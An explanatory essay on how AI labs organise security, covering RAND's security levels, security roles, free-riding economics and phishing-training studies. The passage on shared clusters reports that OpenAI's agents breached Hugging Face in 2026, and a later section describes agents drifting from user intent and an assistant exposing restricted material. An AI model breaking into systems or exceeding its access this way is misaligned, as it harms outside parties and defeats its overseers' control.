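# How AI Labs Organise Security: Dedicated Teams and Shared Responsibility

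## What a lab has to protect and the work this involves

AI labs are companies and research organisations that build or study advanced AI models, from frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to nonprofits with a handful of staff. Other people want to steal, spy on or damage what labs hold, so every lab has a security function, which is the work of protecting its systems, information, premises and people, whoever does it. Some labs have a dedicated security team, whose members work mainly on security and answer for its results. Others rely on distributed responsibility, in which researchers, engineers and operations staff handle security alongside their other work. Many arrangements fall between the two. The right one for a lab depends first on what it holds and who might target it.

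Security engineers traditionally protect three properties of a system. Confidentiality means keeping sensitive information secret, so someone who copies a model breaches it. Integrity means keeping data and models free of unauthorised changes, such as a planted hidden behaviour. Availability means keeping systems running. *AI Integrity*, from the policy think tank IAPS, applies these properties to AI. IAPS considers integrity badly neglected. The most detailed public work is on confidentiality, particularly that of two very different assets, model weights and algorithmic insights.

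### Weights and insights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, its structure before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry task force on lab security, added in the talk *Security* that a thief can remove the developer's safety training.

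Weights are large files, which helps the defender. The largest already took up terabytes in 2024. A lab can keep every copy on a few guarded servers, let staff use the model without reading the file, and limit how fast data leaves those servers.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make AI systems better, such as a new architecture, a way of cleaning training data or a trick for running a model faster. No lab can keep these in one place. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, also for RAND, give the example of a training recipe that exists at once as code, internal documentation and knowledge in its developers' heads. A lab that locks down the code can still lose the recipe through a stolen document or an indiscreet conversation. Experts at the study's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism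 in the transformer, the architecture underlying modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Stolen weights give the thief one working model straight away, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone increase effective computing power roughly threefold per year.

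### Attackers and security levels

A threat model is a stated view of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. RAND gave labs a common scale for this in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier companies and national security officials, and listed 38 attack vectors (ways of getting at the weights) in nine categories, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, then estimated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for each class. They generally assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it blocks.

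Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is defined by the class of attacker a system can likely thwart. A system at SL3, for example, can likely thwart an attacker of the third class. The measures listed under each level are the experts' estimate of the minimum needed to reach it. RAND did not offer them as a certification standard.

The July 2026 study extends the scale to insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, kept the five classes of attacker and the nine categories, and identified 44 attack vectors. Six of these are new, including former employees, elicitation (drawing secrets out of someone in conversation) and looking over a researcher's shoulder. The resulting insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, add measures to those for weights. A lab can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

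| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Rough upper limit of one operation | A measure for weights | A further measure for insights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor authentication | Intrusion detection systems |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops | Sensitive research only for teams that need it |
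| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Access only through software that hinders copying | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Hardware limits on the rate of output | Cryptographic separation between compartments |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network | No remote work; government-style vetting |

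The scale's lower levels deserve more trust than its upper ones. Both studies drew on real cases, but the levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about levels 1 and 2 than about levels 4 and 5. Some experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged SL5 impossible to reach in 2024. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and said some weights were still on researchers' laptops, which SL2 forbids. This was one well-placed person's impression, and it is now a year and a half old.

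In this framework, strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. Excellent network defences, for example, are no help if someone has left a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine. A lab therefore has to cover all the categories, and because they call for quite different skills, this greatly affects how it organises itself.

### The jobs in a security function

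The labs' recruitment pages give a fair idea of the security work they want done, but are no evidence of how well it gets done. The work falls into roughly seven jobs.

- Architecture means designing systems so that one break-in does not open everything. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, a job advertisement, includes encrypting checkpoints, the copies of a model that engineers save during training.
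- Identity and access means deciding which person or program can reach what, on the principle of least privilege: only the access the work needs. One team in Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a guide for job candidates, issues and regularly replaces the credentials that protect weights, customer data and training data.
- Code and design review means looking for ways to make a system fail before it goes into use. Anthropic's reviewers also run a bug bounty, checking the flaws that outside hackers report and arranging the fixes.
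- Monitoring and incident response means detecting, containing and investigating security failures, then recovering from them. Anthropic has its responders write the playbooks for this and take turns on call.
- Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access causes harm, on purpose, under pressure or by mistake; the investigator in Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* analyses logs and interviews employees.
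- Physical and personnel security covers buildings, equipment and the vetting of staff. At SL3, RAND would have someone routinely sweep the premises for unauthorised devices. OpenAI also employs people to manage security clearances for its government work.
- Compliance means showing that protections exist and work. OpenAI's *GRC Program Manager, Audit & Controls* (the letters stand for governance, risk and compliance) involves linking each risk to a control, an owner and the evidence an auditor will want to see.

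### Why research labs are hard to secure

A bank needs all seven jobs too, but a payment system does much the same thing every day, so security staff can learn what normal activity looks like. Research experiments vary widely and change fast, and researchers need enough access to be productive, as OpenAI noted in 2024 in *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*. Part of OpenAI's answer was its own tool that grants researchers limited access for a limited time, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. This reduces how much access is open at any time, but someone still has to decide what access each new experiment needs.

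Labs also share information widely internally, because the people who improve a model and the people who make it run efficiently all need to know how it works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting insights, meaning that the lab divides its secrets so that few people hold the complete set. Thiergart objected that the extreme version common in secret government programmes would reduce labs' productivity too much. The two positions are compatible at ISL2, which calls for just an informal habit of sharing sensitive work only with those who need it. Thiergart's objection applies at ISL5, where nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments, although researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge this drawback themselves.

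Large shared computing clusters are also hard to secure because many experiments run side by side and depend on the same supporting services, so a flaw in one service can expose unrelated work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then went through its research workloads one at a time, removing potentially vulnerable shared services and cutting standing privileges, which are access rights that stay open permanently. OpenAI reported that this work came at great cost and delayed frontier research.

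A lab's staff are also targets, since rival companies recruit them openly and foreign intelligence services have reason to recruit them secretly. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence, the gathering of secrets through people, as the most pressing category of threat. It includes bribery, extortion, seduction and planting agents among job candidates, as well as carelessness in conversation. The experts thought even the weakest class of attacker could exploit the risk from former employees. Thiergart cited an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. Governments handle such risks with security clearances, but Thiergart considered the American process too slow for AI companies, which also depend heavily on foreign technical staff.

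AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, now use internal systems alongside staff. Anthropic's identity team treats agents that work for hours as a new class of identity and is adapting its access rules to them. An agent can cause a leak without any bad intent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show restricted material to an employee who has no right to see it. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), writing mainly for government agencies and contractors, recommend treating AI models with authorised access as insider risks. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, goes further in Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm*, calling an agent that drifts from its user's intent "indistinguishable from an insider attack". From the defender's side that is roughly right, because in both cases the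 logs show valid credentials being misused.

Work on agents also involves AI safety, which outsiders often confuse with security. Security deals with theft, intrusion, spying and sabotage, while safety is broader and concerns the harm AI systems may do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as those on jobs. Inside a lab, the part of safety closest to security is alignment, the work of making a model behave as intended. OpenAI distinguishes alignment, which makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely, from security measures, which limit what an AI system can access or affect, and monitoring, which detects trouble so that people can respond. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice is a safety problem, and a stolen laptop is a security problem. An agent that breaks into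 a server is both, because alignment researchers have to find out why it tried and security engineers have to find out why it succeeded.

### From no owner to a central team

The same seven jobs can fall to very different sets of people. At one end of the range, nobody is responsible for security as a whole. Researchers look after their own accounts and laptops, and someone in operations buys the password manager. A lab can instead make one person responsible for security part-time. This may be a generalist, meaning a capable engineer, researcher or operations person without specialist security experience, or a fractional chief information security officer (CISO), an outside security chief hired part-time. Further along the range, a lab has a full-time security lead, a named person responsible for the security programme. In a large company, this is usually the CISO.

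At the far end, a central team employs specialists and may place some of them inside research or product teams as embedded security engineers. At this size, the specialists' work and the security work of other staff complement each other. Anthropic has separate teams for infrastructure, identity, application security, detection, incident response and hardware, among others. It also wants every engineer to be able to act as a security champion, a term that usually means a member of an ordinary team who serves as its security contact while keeping their main job. One of its central teams builds shared tools with secure default settings so that other engineers can work safely without becoming security experts.

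RAND's security levels include requirements for the people who do security, which limit how a lab can organise the work, though RAND does not prescribe an organisation chart. SL1 requires a basic ability to respond to incidents, which a lab might conceivably manage without a security owner. SL2 requires qualified people to be available at all times. One person cannot provide that alone, so a small lab would need a second specialist or an outside service. SL2 also requires managers to promote a security mindset, the habit of asking how someone could deliberately make a system fail. SL3 requires staff with experience of advanced persistent threats, the patient and often state-backed intruders who stay inside a network for months or years. By SL4 the team must be able to discover unknown software flaws itself, and it must have the power to refuse to compromise on security when others in the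 organisation want to.

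## Why responsibility shared by everyone can leave gaps

When everyone in a lab shares responsibility for security, each person decides separately how much effort to put into it. A researcher who spends an afternoon checking who can open a folder of training code loses that time, but the whole lab benefits. Economists call a benefit that everyone receives, whether or not they helped produce it, a public good. They expect people acting separately to produce too little of it, because each can free-ride, enjoying the benefit while leaving the work to others.

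The economist Hal Varian applied this idea to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). He argued that how much free riding to expect depends on how people's efforts combine. He took the question from Hirshleifer (1983), who described an imaginary island called Anarchia, where each family maintains its own stretch of the flood wall. The sea comes in over the laziest family's stretch, however well the others build theirs.

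### Three ways for efforts to combine

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the efforts of n people, and let F be their combined effective effort. The chance that protection succeeds, P(F), rises with F, but each extra unit of F adds less than the one before. Person i gains vᵢ if protection succeeds and loses cᵢ for each unit of effort, so that person's expected payoff is P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ. Varian considers three formulas for F.

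- Total effort: F = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Everyone's work adds to the same wall.
- Weakest link: F = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). The lowest point of the wall decides whether it holds.
- Best effort, which Varian calls best shot: F = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). There are several walls, and only the highest matters.

For each formula, he looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own effort.

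Protection that depends on total effort is the classic setting for free riding. Suppose protection succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−X), where X is total effort. (*A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) uses the same exponential form for its security games.) Ten people each gain 4 from success and lose 1 for each unit of effort they make. A little more effort raises a person's own expected gain by 4e^(−X) per unit, so individuals stop adding effort when this falls to 1. That happens at X = ln 4, or about 1.39 units, where protection succeeds 75% of the time. An organisation that counts all ten gains would keep adding effort until 40e^(−X) falls to 1, at X = ln 40, or about 3.69 units, where protection succeeds 97.5% of the time. The extra 2.3 units would raise the group's expected gain from 30 to 39, but no individual would gain enough to justify supplying them.

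Hiring more people of the same kind does not help. With twenty people, each still stops at 75%, while the organisation would now want 98.75%.

If one of the ten gains 8 from success instead of 4, that person keeps working until protection reaches 87.5%. The other nine then do nothing, because a further unit of work would bring each of them only half of what it costs. Varian's general result for total effort is that the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. That person may not be the one who can do the work at the lowest cost, as efficiency requires. A worried researcher might spend a weekend on a job that an experienced security engineer would finish in an hour. Varian's remedy is to fine the person with the lowest cost for the losses that a failure causes everyone else. A lab could not fine an engineer the value of a stolen model,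 but it gets some of the same effect by hiring a specialist who is accountable for the result.

### When one mistake is enough

Free riding mostly disappears in the weakest-link case, because nobody can rely on a colleague's extra effort. People match the lowest effort they see, up to the level they would choose for themselves. Any common level is therefore an equilibrium, from zero up to the level the least motivated person would choose. With the ten identical people above, the best equilibrium again gives 75%. This time the organisation would not want more, because raising the minimum by one unit takes ten units of work.

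Problems arise when people differ. If one of the ten finds effort twice as burdensome as the rest do, that person stops at 50%, and any greater care by the other nine achieves nothing. The organisation would have preferred 72.5%. Varian proposes a standard of due care, with a penalty for anyone who falls below it. The standard also gives people a common level to settle on. A lab's flat rule that nobody keeps weights on a laptop works this way.

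A standard can require people to be careful, but careful people still make mistakes. Suppose that 500 people all follow the rules and each independently has a 1% chance of falling for a fake message. The chance that none of them falls for it is 0.99^500, or 0.7%, so the chance that at least one does is 99.3%. Halving the individual chance to 0.5% leaves a 91.8% chance of at least one victim. Trials can measure how much phishing training helps, but it would have to cut the individual chance to about 1 in 4,700 to bring the lab's chance down to 10%. In a lab of ten people, an individual chance of 1% gives a chance of just under 10% that at least one person falls for the message.

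The 99.3% figure assumes that people are fooled independently of one another. But a crude message may fool nobody while a convincing one fools dozens, so the chance that a single message fools at least one person is lower than 99.3%, though an attacker can raise it by sending more messages.

### When nobody in particular has the job

In the best-effort case, one person does the work and the rest free-ride, but the model often cannot predict who that person will be. Any of the ten identical people could be the one who puts in 1.39 units of effort. Even someone who gains 8 from success may do nothing if a colleague has already achieved a 75% chance of success. They cannot add to the colleague's work, so to do better they would have to start from nothing and put in 2.08 units to raise their expected gain from 6 to 7. If everyone assumes that somebody else has probably taken the job, it may not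 get done.

Shared responsibility can produce something similar to the bystander effect, in which a person in a group is less likely to act than a person who alone has the task. This diffusion of responsibility can happen without selfishness, because each person assumes that someone else will act. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) tested for the effect at Meta, where engineers often ask a whole team to review a change to the company's code. The experiment covered 12,500 engineers. Whenever engineers in one half had asked only a team, the software also named one person, chosen at random from the three it rated most suitable. Naming someone cut the time that changes spent in review by 11.6%, with no detectable change in how long reviewers looked at each one.

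Chance decided which engineers got a named reviewer, so this is good evidence that naming one made the difference. However, it covers only the speed of review, not how many flaws the reviewers caught. The effect is also fairly modest, since teams eventually reviewed most changes without a named person. Shared responsibility may work relatively well for code review, because the author is waiting and can chase people. Nobody is waiting for a forgotten server to be updated, so the gap there is probably wider.

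### Programmers, testers and architects

The most practical use of Varian's model so far is in deciding whom to hire. *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), by Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, points out that the correctness of a program can depend on its most careless programmer (the weakest link), while the search for vulnerabilities may depend on the sum of everyone's testing (total effort). Adding people makes a system more reliable in the total-effort case and less reliable in the weakest-link case, because each new person may be the worst so far. Anderson and Moore concluded that software companies should hire more testers, and fewer but more competent programmers. Their *Information Security Economics* (2007) adds the security architect as an example of best effort. This would imply that a company gains more from one excellent architect than from several average ones, though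 they do not say so.

Microsoft had more test engineers than software engineers by the early 2000s, according to *Economics* (2020), a chapter of Anderson's textbook on security engineering. This fits the argument, but testers also look for ordinary faults, so security may not have been the main reason for having so many.

Studies of real code give some support to the advice about programmers. *Code Ownership in Open-Source AI Software Security* (Wen, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) examined five AI projects, including TensorFlow and PyTorch, two of the main libraries for building models. Files tended to have fewer vulnerabilities when they had fewer minor contributors, meaning people who had made less than 10% of the changes to a file. This is only a correlation, and a rather fragile one. Complicated files may attract both more contributors and more flaws. The supposedly sound code used for comparison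 also came from TensorFlow alone, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between projects.

A study of Google's Chromium browser complicates the assumption behind the advice about testers, that more checking finds more flaws. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* covered 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the study accounted for file size, perhaps because risky files attract more reviewers. But files were less likely to be vulnerable when their reviewers had fixed vulnerabilities before, which suggests that reviewers' experience matters as well as their number.

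A reviewer who has never seen a certain kind of flaw may not find it, however long they look. Varian's model can represent skill as getting more done in an hour, which does not quite capture this limitation. Anderson and Moore also admit that their own advice is difficult to apply because programmers' competence is hard to measure. A lab without security experts will find it especially hard to judge whether a candidate has that expertise.

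### A lab's tasks in the three cases

None of this work is about AI labs, but the labs' tasks fit the same three cases reasonably well. The sorting below is approximate because many tasks fit more than one case.

| Task | Closest case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting fake messages, bribes and indiscreet talk | Weakest link | One person may know or control enough |
| Keeping weights off unprotected machines | Weakest link | A thief needs only one copy |
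| Reviewing code and testing systems for flaws | Total effort | More skilled hours find more flaws |
| Working through alerts and access logs | Total effort | Each unread alert may hide an intruder |
| Designing the access system and its default settings | Best effort | Everyone relies on the same design |
| Noticing and reporting something odd | Best effort | One early report can alert the whole lab |

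Shared responsibility works best for reporting, because a larger staff makes it more likely that someone will report a problem. If 500 people each independently have a 1% chance of reporting a suspicious message, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of them will do so. But people may assume that a colleague has already reported the message, and a report is useless unless someone has the job of reading it and acting on it.

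A lab can also change which case a task belongs to. For example, a hardware security key is a small device that completes a login only on the genuine site, so a person who falls for a fake login page has no reusable password to give away. Suppose such a control stops 99 of every 100 deceptions that would otherwise succeed. Each person's chance of letting an attacker in drops from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance that at least one person in a lab of 500 does so drops from 99.3% to about 5%, a far larger reduction than halving everyone's gullibility achieved. Security against this attack now depends mainly on the few people who choose and set up the control, which makes it close to a best-effort task.

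The calculation somewhat overstates the control's benefit. A security key does not stop an employee from taking a bribe or describing a training recipe to a friend. A shared control can also fail for everyone at once, the same risk that led OpenAI to remove shared services from its research workloads. A lab that moves responsibility from 500 people to one system needs someone competent to look after that system.

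### Norms, attackers and reliance on the team

The people in Varian's model care only about what they personally gain or lose, so the 75% in the example is too pessimistic as a forecast. Real staff also have professional pride and have to keep working together. *Economics* explains how repeated dealings can make cooperation worthwhile, since someone who lets a colleague down today may need that colleague's help next week. This works best when people can see what others do. Everyone notices a late code review, but hardly anyone notices when a colleague approves a login request without reading it. Norms can also become lax. If senior researchers visibly ignore a rule, the weakest-link model predicts that others will see little point in following it.

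Attackers make the problem worse than the basic model suggests because they respond to what defenders do. Varian adds an adversary whose effort cancels out the defender's. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter attacks. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the attacker persists and the defender has to make as much effort as it can. A single researcher bears only a small part of the loss from stolen weights, so an attacker who would give up against a lab that counted its whole loss might persist against staff who each count only their own share.

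Attackers can also choose where to strike. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) analyses a contest in which the defender must hold every asset and the attacker needs just one. In equilibrium, the defender does as well as it would guarding a single asset against an attacker whose budget was multiplied by the number of assets. With equal budgets, the defender succeeds half the time when it has one asset and 5% of the time when it has ten. With ten assets, it needs ten times the attacker's budget to succeed half the time. Real assets differ in value and exposure, so these figures are not literal estimates for labs. They suggest that having fewer things to defend, such as copies of the weights, can help more than defending each one a little better. People who each guard their own part of a lab are badly placed to see this, because it requires knowing what all the parts are.

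A dedicated team can provide that overview, but it may also make everyone else less careful. In a model from *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026), two parties each run an independent safeguard, and one working safeguard is enough to protect both. If protection is worth 1 to each party and a safeguard that works with probability x costs x², a party that expects no help chooses a safeguard that works half the time. Two of those would protect the pair 75% of the time. When each party counts on the other, both choose a safeguard that works a third of the time, and protection falls to 56%. If a security team whose safeguard works 90% of the time replaces one party, the other cuts its own to 5%, but overall protection is still 90.5%.

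On these numbers, the lab should hire the team and accept the loss of effort. Anderson and Moore describe more worrying cases of such reliance in other fields. Airlines, for example, may decide not to screen luggage transferred from a carrier they believe to be careful. Anderson and Moore also report that British banks spent more on security than American ones but suffered more fraud. They attribute this to staff growing careless because they knew nobody would take customers' complaints seriously.

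How much it matters when staff leave security work to others depends on the task. If researchers test code less because specialists test it more, the total amount of testing may still rise. But if a researcher copies weights to a laptop, assuming the security team will handle the risk, testing elsewhere can't fix the weakness this creates. A security team therefore has to tell staff which jobs it has taken over and which still depend on every staff member.

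## How labs try to make researchers security-minded

Even a lab with a good security team depends on researchers to judge what they can say at a conference, whether a request looks odd and how much access an experiment needs. Labs therefore try to give them at least some of the security mindset. Specialists disagree about how teachable it is, and the largest recent field studies of staff training have found small effects or none.

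### What the mindset is

In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the security technologist Bruce Schneier recalls opening an ant farm that came without ants. The buyer wrote an address on a card, and the company posted the ants. A friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He writes that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail.

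Schneier suspected that a security mindset is far harder to teach than cryptography or even safecracking. So he was curious about a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno had students write security reviews of everyday things, such as traffic lights and safe deposit boxes. One student had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and wondered whether a thief could do the same.

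In the fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains why ordinary testing is no substitute for a security mindset. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input can receive about 10^2400 different inputs. Suppose that 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs per second would take around 10^2291 seconds to find one, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. An attacker who understands the program can search deliberately and may find one quickly. A researcher whose code has run smoothly for a year therefore knows little about how well it would withstand an attack.

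Yudkowsky distinguishes ordinary paranoia, imagining attacks and blocking each one, from the rarer skill of finding the assumptions that a system's security rests on and removing as many as possible. To protect a file of passwords, for example, an ordinary paranoid programmer encrypts the file and hides the key somewhere else. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to make it do so. A programmer with the rarer skill stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check against what a user types but cannot turn back into the password. Hiding seven keys in seven places would achieve much less, because someone who can read two of them has probably found a way to read the whole disk.

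People with the deeper skill also worry about faults that seem harmless. Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a reply to Schneier, describes companies that sent automated emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Someone registered the domain and began to receive the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. The companies presumably assumed that stray replies went nowhere. A lab makes a similar assumption when it lets an experiment read a folder that the experiment never uses.

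### Whether a lab can add it later

In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky argues that a company building something new cannot acquire the deeper skill by hiring an adviser late. The adviser would have to win an argument over every unsafe default and would soon run out of influence. Founders who lack the skill would also struggle to recognise it in a candidate. Security also depends on every part of the system that an attacker can reach and everything those parts interact with, so adding it late means rebuilding much of the system. His fictional expert asks for three experienced professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a cofounder.

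He uses odds to argue that advice helps projects that are already reasonably well run and is nearly useless to the ones that need it most. If the odds against a project being secure are a million to one, advice that improves them fivefold still leaves them at 200,000 to one. The same improvement would raise a 15% chance of success to about 47%.

Yudkowsky supports these claims with experience and analogy, but no measurements. His main evidence that the skill is rare is the poor security of the internet, which weak incentives could explain just as well. PayPal is a possible counterexample, since it faced serious fraud only after launching and then became good at fighting it. Yudkowsky also concedes that, for a simple system, a smart ordinary paranoid could do tolerably well by looking up standard practice and using software that professionals have already checked.

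Much of a lab's security is of this simpler kind, since its email, laptops and cloud accounts are much like those anywhere else. A cluster where AI agents run alongside hundreds of changing experiments is much closer to Yudkowsky's hard case. A lab therefore needs people with the rare skill in a few places, where they are involved early and have authority, and can rely on habits and safe defaults in most others. Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) makes the case for defaults: "You can't 'fix' people, but you can fix the tools." This fits with Yudkowsky's view, because password hashing is itself a default that a few skilled people designed and that protects millions who have never heard of it.

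### Induction and annual training

Most organisations give new staff a security course and repeat it every year. Staff can at least learn the rules, the reasons for them and whom to contact. The reasons matter because, as Jarrah Bloomfield points out in a career guide for the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, security people regularly ask colleagues to accept extra hurdles. In the discussion that follows the guide, a contributor describes contractors who wrote security policies for a company with altruistic aims. The contractors urged staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale, although sales were not why it wanted security. Researchers who joined a lab for its mission may well ignore a course that appeals to sales.

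Security courses may do little to change behaviour. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, during 2023. Every employee had to complete annual training that dealt heavily with phishing, meaning fake messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password. People who had finished the course in the past month fell for simulated phishing about as often as people who had last taken it more than a year earlier. This comparison could miss a permanent benefit, since everyone had to take the course at some point. But earlier studies found that what people learn from such courses fades within months, so a permanent benefit seems unlikely.

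Rozema and Davis reached a similar conclusion in a randomised comparison, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025). They assigned staff at an American financial technology firm to video lectures with a quiz, the same lectures plus interactive exercises, or no training until the study was over. Each of the 12,511 participants then received one simulated phishing email within three months. Neither course made a statistically significant difference to how many people clicked or how many reported the message, and the estimated effects were negligible. The untrained group was small, which makes the comparison less precise. An earlier poster from the same project, Rozema and Davis's *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), described a 37% increase in reporting after interactive training, from a sample of about 4,000. A lab that sees a similar gain in its own small pilot should probably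 wait for more data.

### Simulated phishing

Many employers also send staff fake phishing emails without warning. Anyone who clicks the link sees a page of advice, on the theory that people learn best just after a mistake. To test this, Ho and colleagues randomly divided the hospital staff into five groups of roughly 3,950. Four groups saw different kinds of advice after clicking, and the fifth saw only an error page. Over eight months, the click rate in the trained groups was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than in the fifth group.

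The wording of the message mattered far more than training. An email about resetting an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change in holiday policy fooled 30.8%. With the holiday email, 31.0% of the untrained group clicked, compared with an average of about 30.7% across the trained groups. By the end of the study, 56% of staff had clicked at least once, including some who had avoided the early messages.

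One reason for the weak effect is that only people who click get the advice, and most of them ignore it. More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who did not, but Ho and colleagues cannot rule out that the people who finish are more careful to begin with. Making training mandatory is not an obvious remedy either, because the courses at the financial firm were mandatory.

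The advice page may even backfire. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one message clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, such as their jobs or technical knowledge. After adjusting for these, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that a mistake without consequences may embolden people. Pages that pressed people to report suspicious messages largely removed the effect, while pages that marked up the warning signs in the email slightly increased it. This was not a randomised experiment, so the conclusions about page design are tentative.

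Google's security team has a more basic objection to the phishing tests that US government rules require the company to run every year. The team says the tests bring thousands of needless reports and leave employees feeling tricked. Some tests also require the company to switch off defences that would normally block the message. The team would rather hold a drill with an email that is labelled as a phishing exercise, explains what a real attack might ask for and tells the reader how to report it. Auditors would get figures such as the time until the first report, instead of a count of people who failed.

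Google has AI labs, but it was describing company-wide practice, and the trials took place at a hospital system, a financial firm and a university. AI researchers may be better than hospital staff at spotting a suspicious web address, but attackers can also tailor messages to them. Rozema and Davis graded their emails by how many visible errors each had and how well each email fitted the recipient's work. The click rate rose from 7% for the emails that were easiest to spot to 15% for the hardest. A well-written message about computing quotas or conference reviews would count as hard to spot in most labs.

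### Threat-modelling sessions

In a threat-modelling session, a research team and a security specialist work out how an attacker could get into a planned project. The session is meant to uncover attacks nobody has considered, whereas phishing training deals with one known type of attack. The researchers know how the experiment works and the specialist knows how such systems fail, so together they can find problems that each would miss alone.

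Yudkowsky suggests an exercise that would suit such a session, though he calls it "screwy" and thinks it probably won't work. The team writes down the story of why its system is safe, using only neutral statements of fact. It could include "Every account that can read the checkpoints requires a security key", which someone can check, but not "The login system keeps attackers out", which only states the hoped-for result. The team then asks which of the statements it believes and which it could stop relying on.

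Some people find it very hard to think like an attacker. In the MIRI dialogue, the inventor of a very weak cipher is asked what could go wrong, and worries that a user who loses the password will never recover the data because the encryption is too strong. A team that holds the session without a specialist may produce a whole list of such worries and feel reassured by it. Threat models also go out of date quickly in research, so a lab should repeat the session when a project gets new data, new access or a new cluster. If no named person is responsible for fixing the problems the session identifies, they may go unfixed.

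The skill seems to improve with practice. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an exam where students had to give the first 100 digits of pi, and so had to find a way to cheat. Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset* has students post everyday observations to a shared chat channel, which a research team could easily do too. These exercises mostly train ordinary paranoia. Yudkowsky thinks many people may never get beyond that, and asks only that they learn the standard deeper ideas, have a professional check their reasoning, and listen to the answer.

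### Security champions

A champion can help a team do this. Champions get some extra training, meet the security team regularly and look at their own team's plans early, while changes are still easy to make. Their most useful skill is recognising when a colleague's design needs a specialist. They already know whom to ask, so they do not need to solve every problem themselves.

The evidence for champions is mostly indirect. Naming a reviewer sped up code review at Meta, and files in Chromium were less likely to be vulnerable when their reviewers had fixed vulnerabilities before. Neither study looked at champions, but together they suggest that a champion should be a named person with experience of fixing flaws. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2022* (2022), a report from a Google research programme that surveys software professionals, suggests that other teams may find it harder to work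 independently when a central group controls all the security requirements. A champion who can settle routine questions avoids some of the delay this causes.

The champion role is most likely to fail when it is added to a full workload. A researcher whose career depends on research results will drop security work before a deadline unless the manager has set time aside for it. The rest of the team may also start leaving all security work to the champion. Anthropic aims for every engineer to be able to act as a champion, which guards against this, but each team still needs to know who will answer security questions on a given day.

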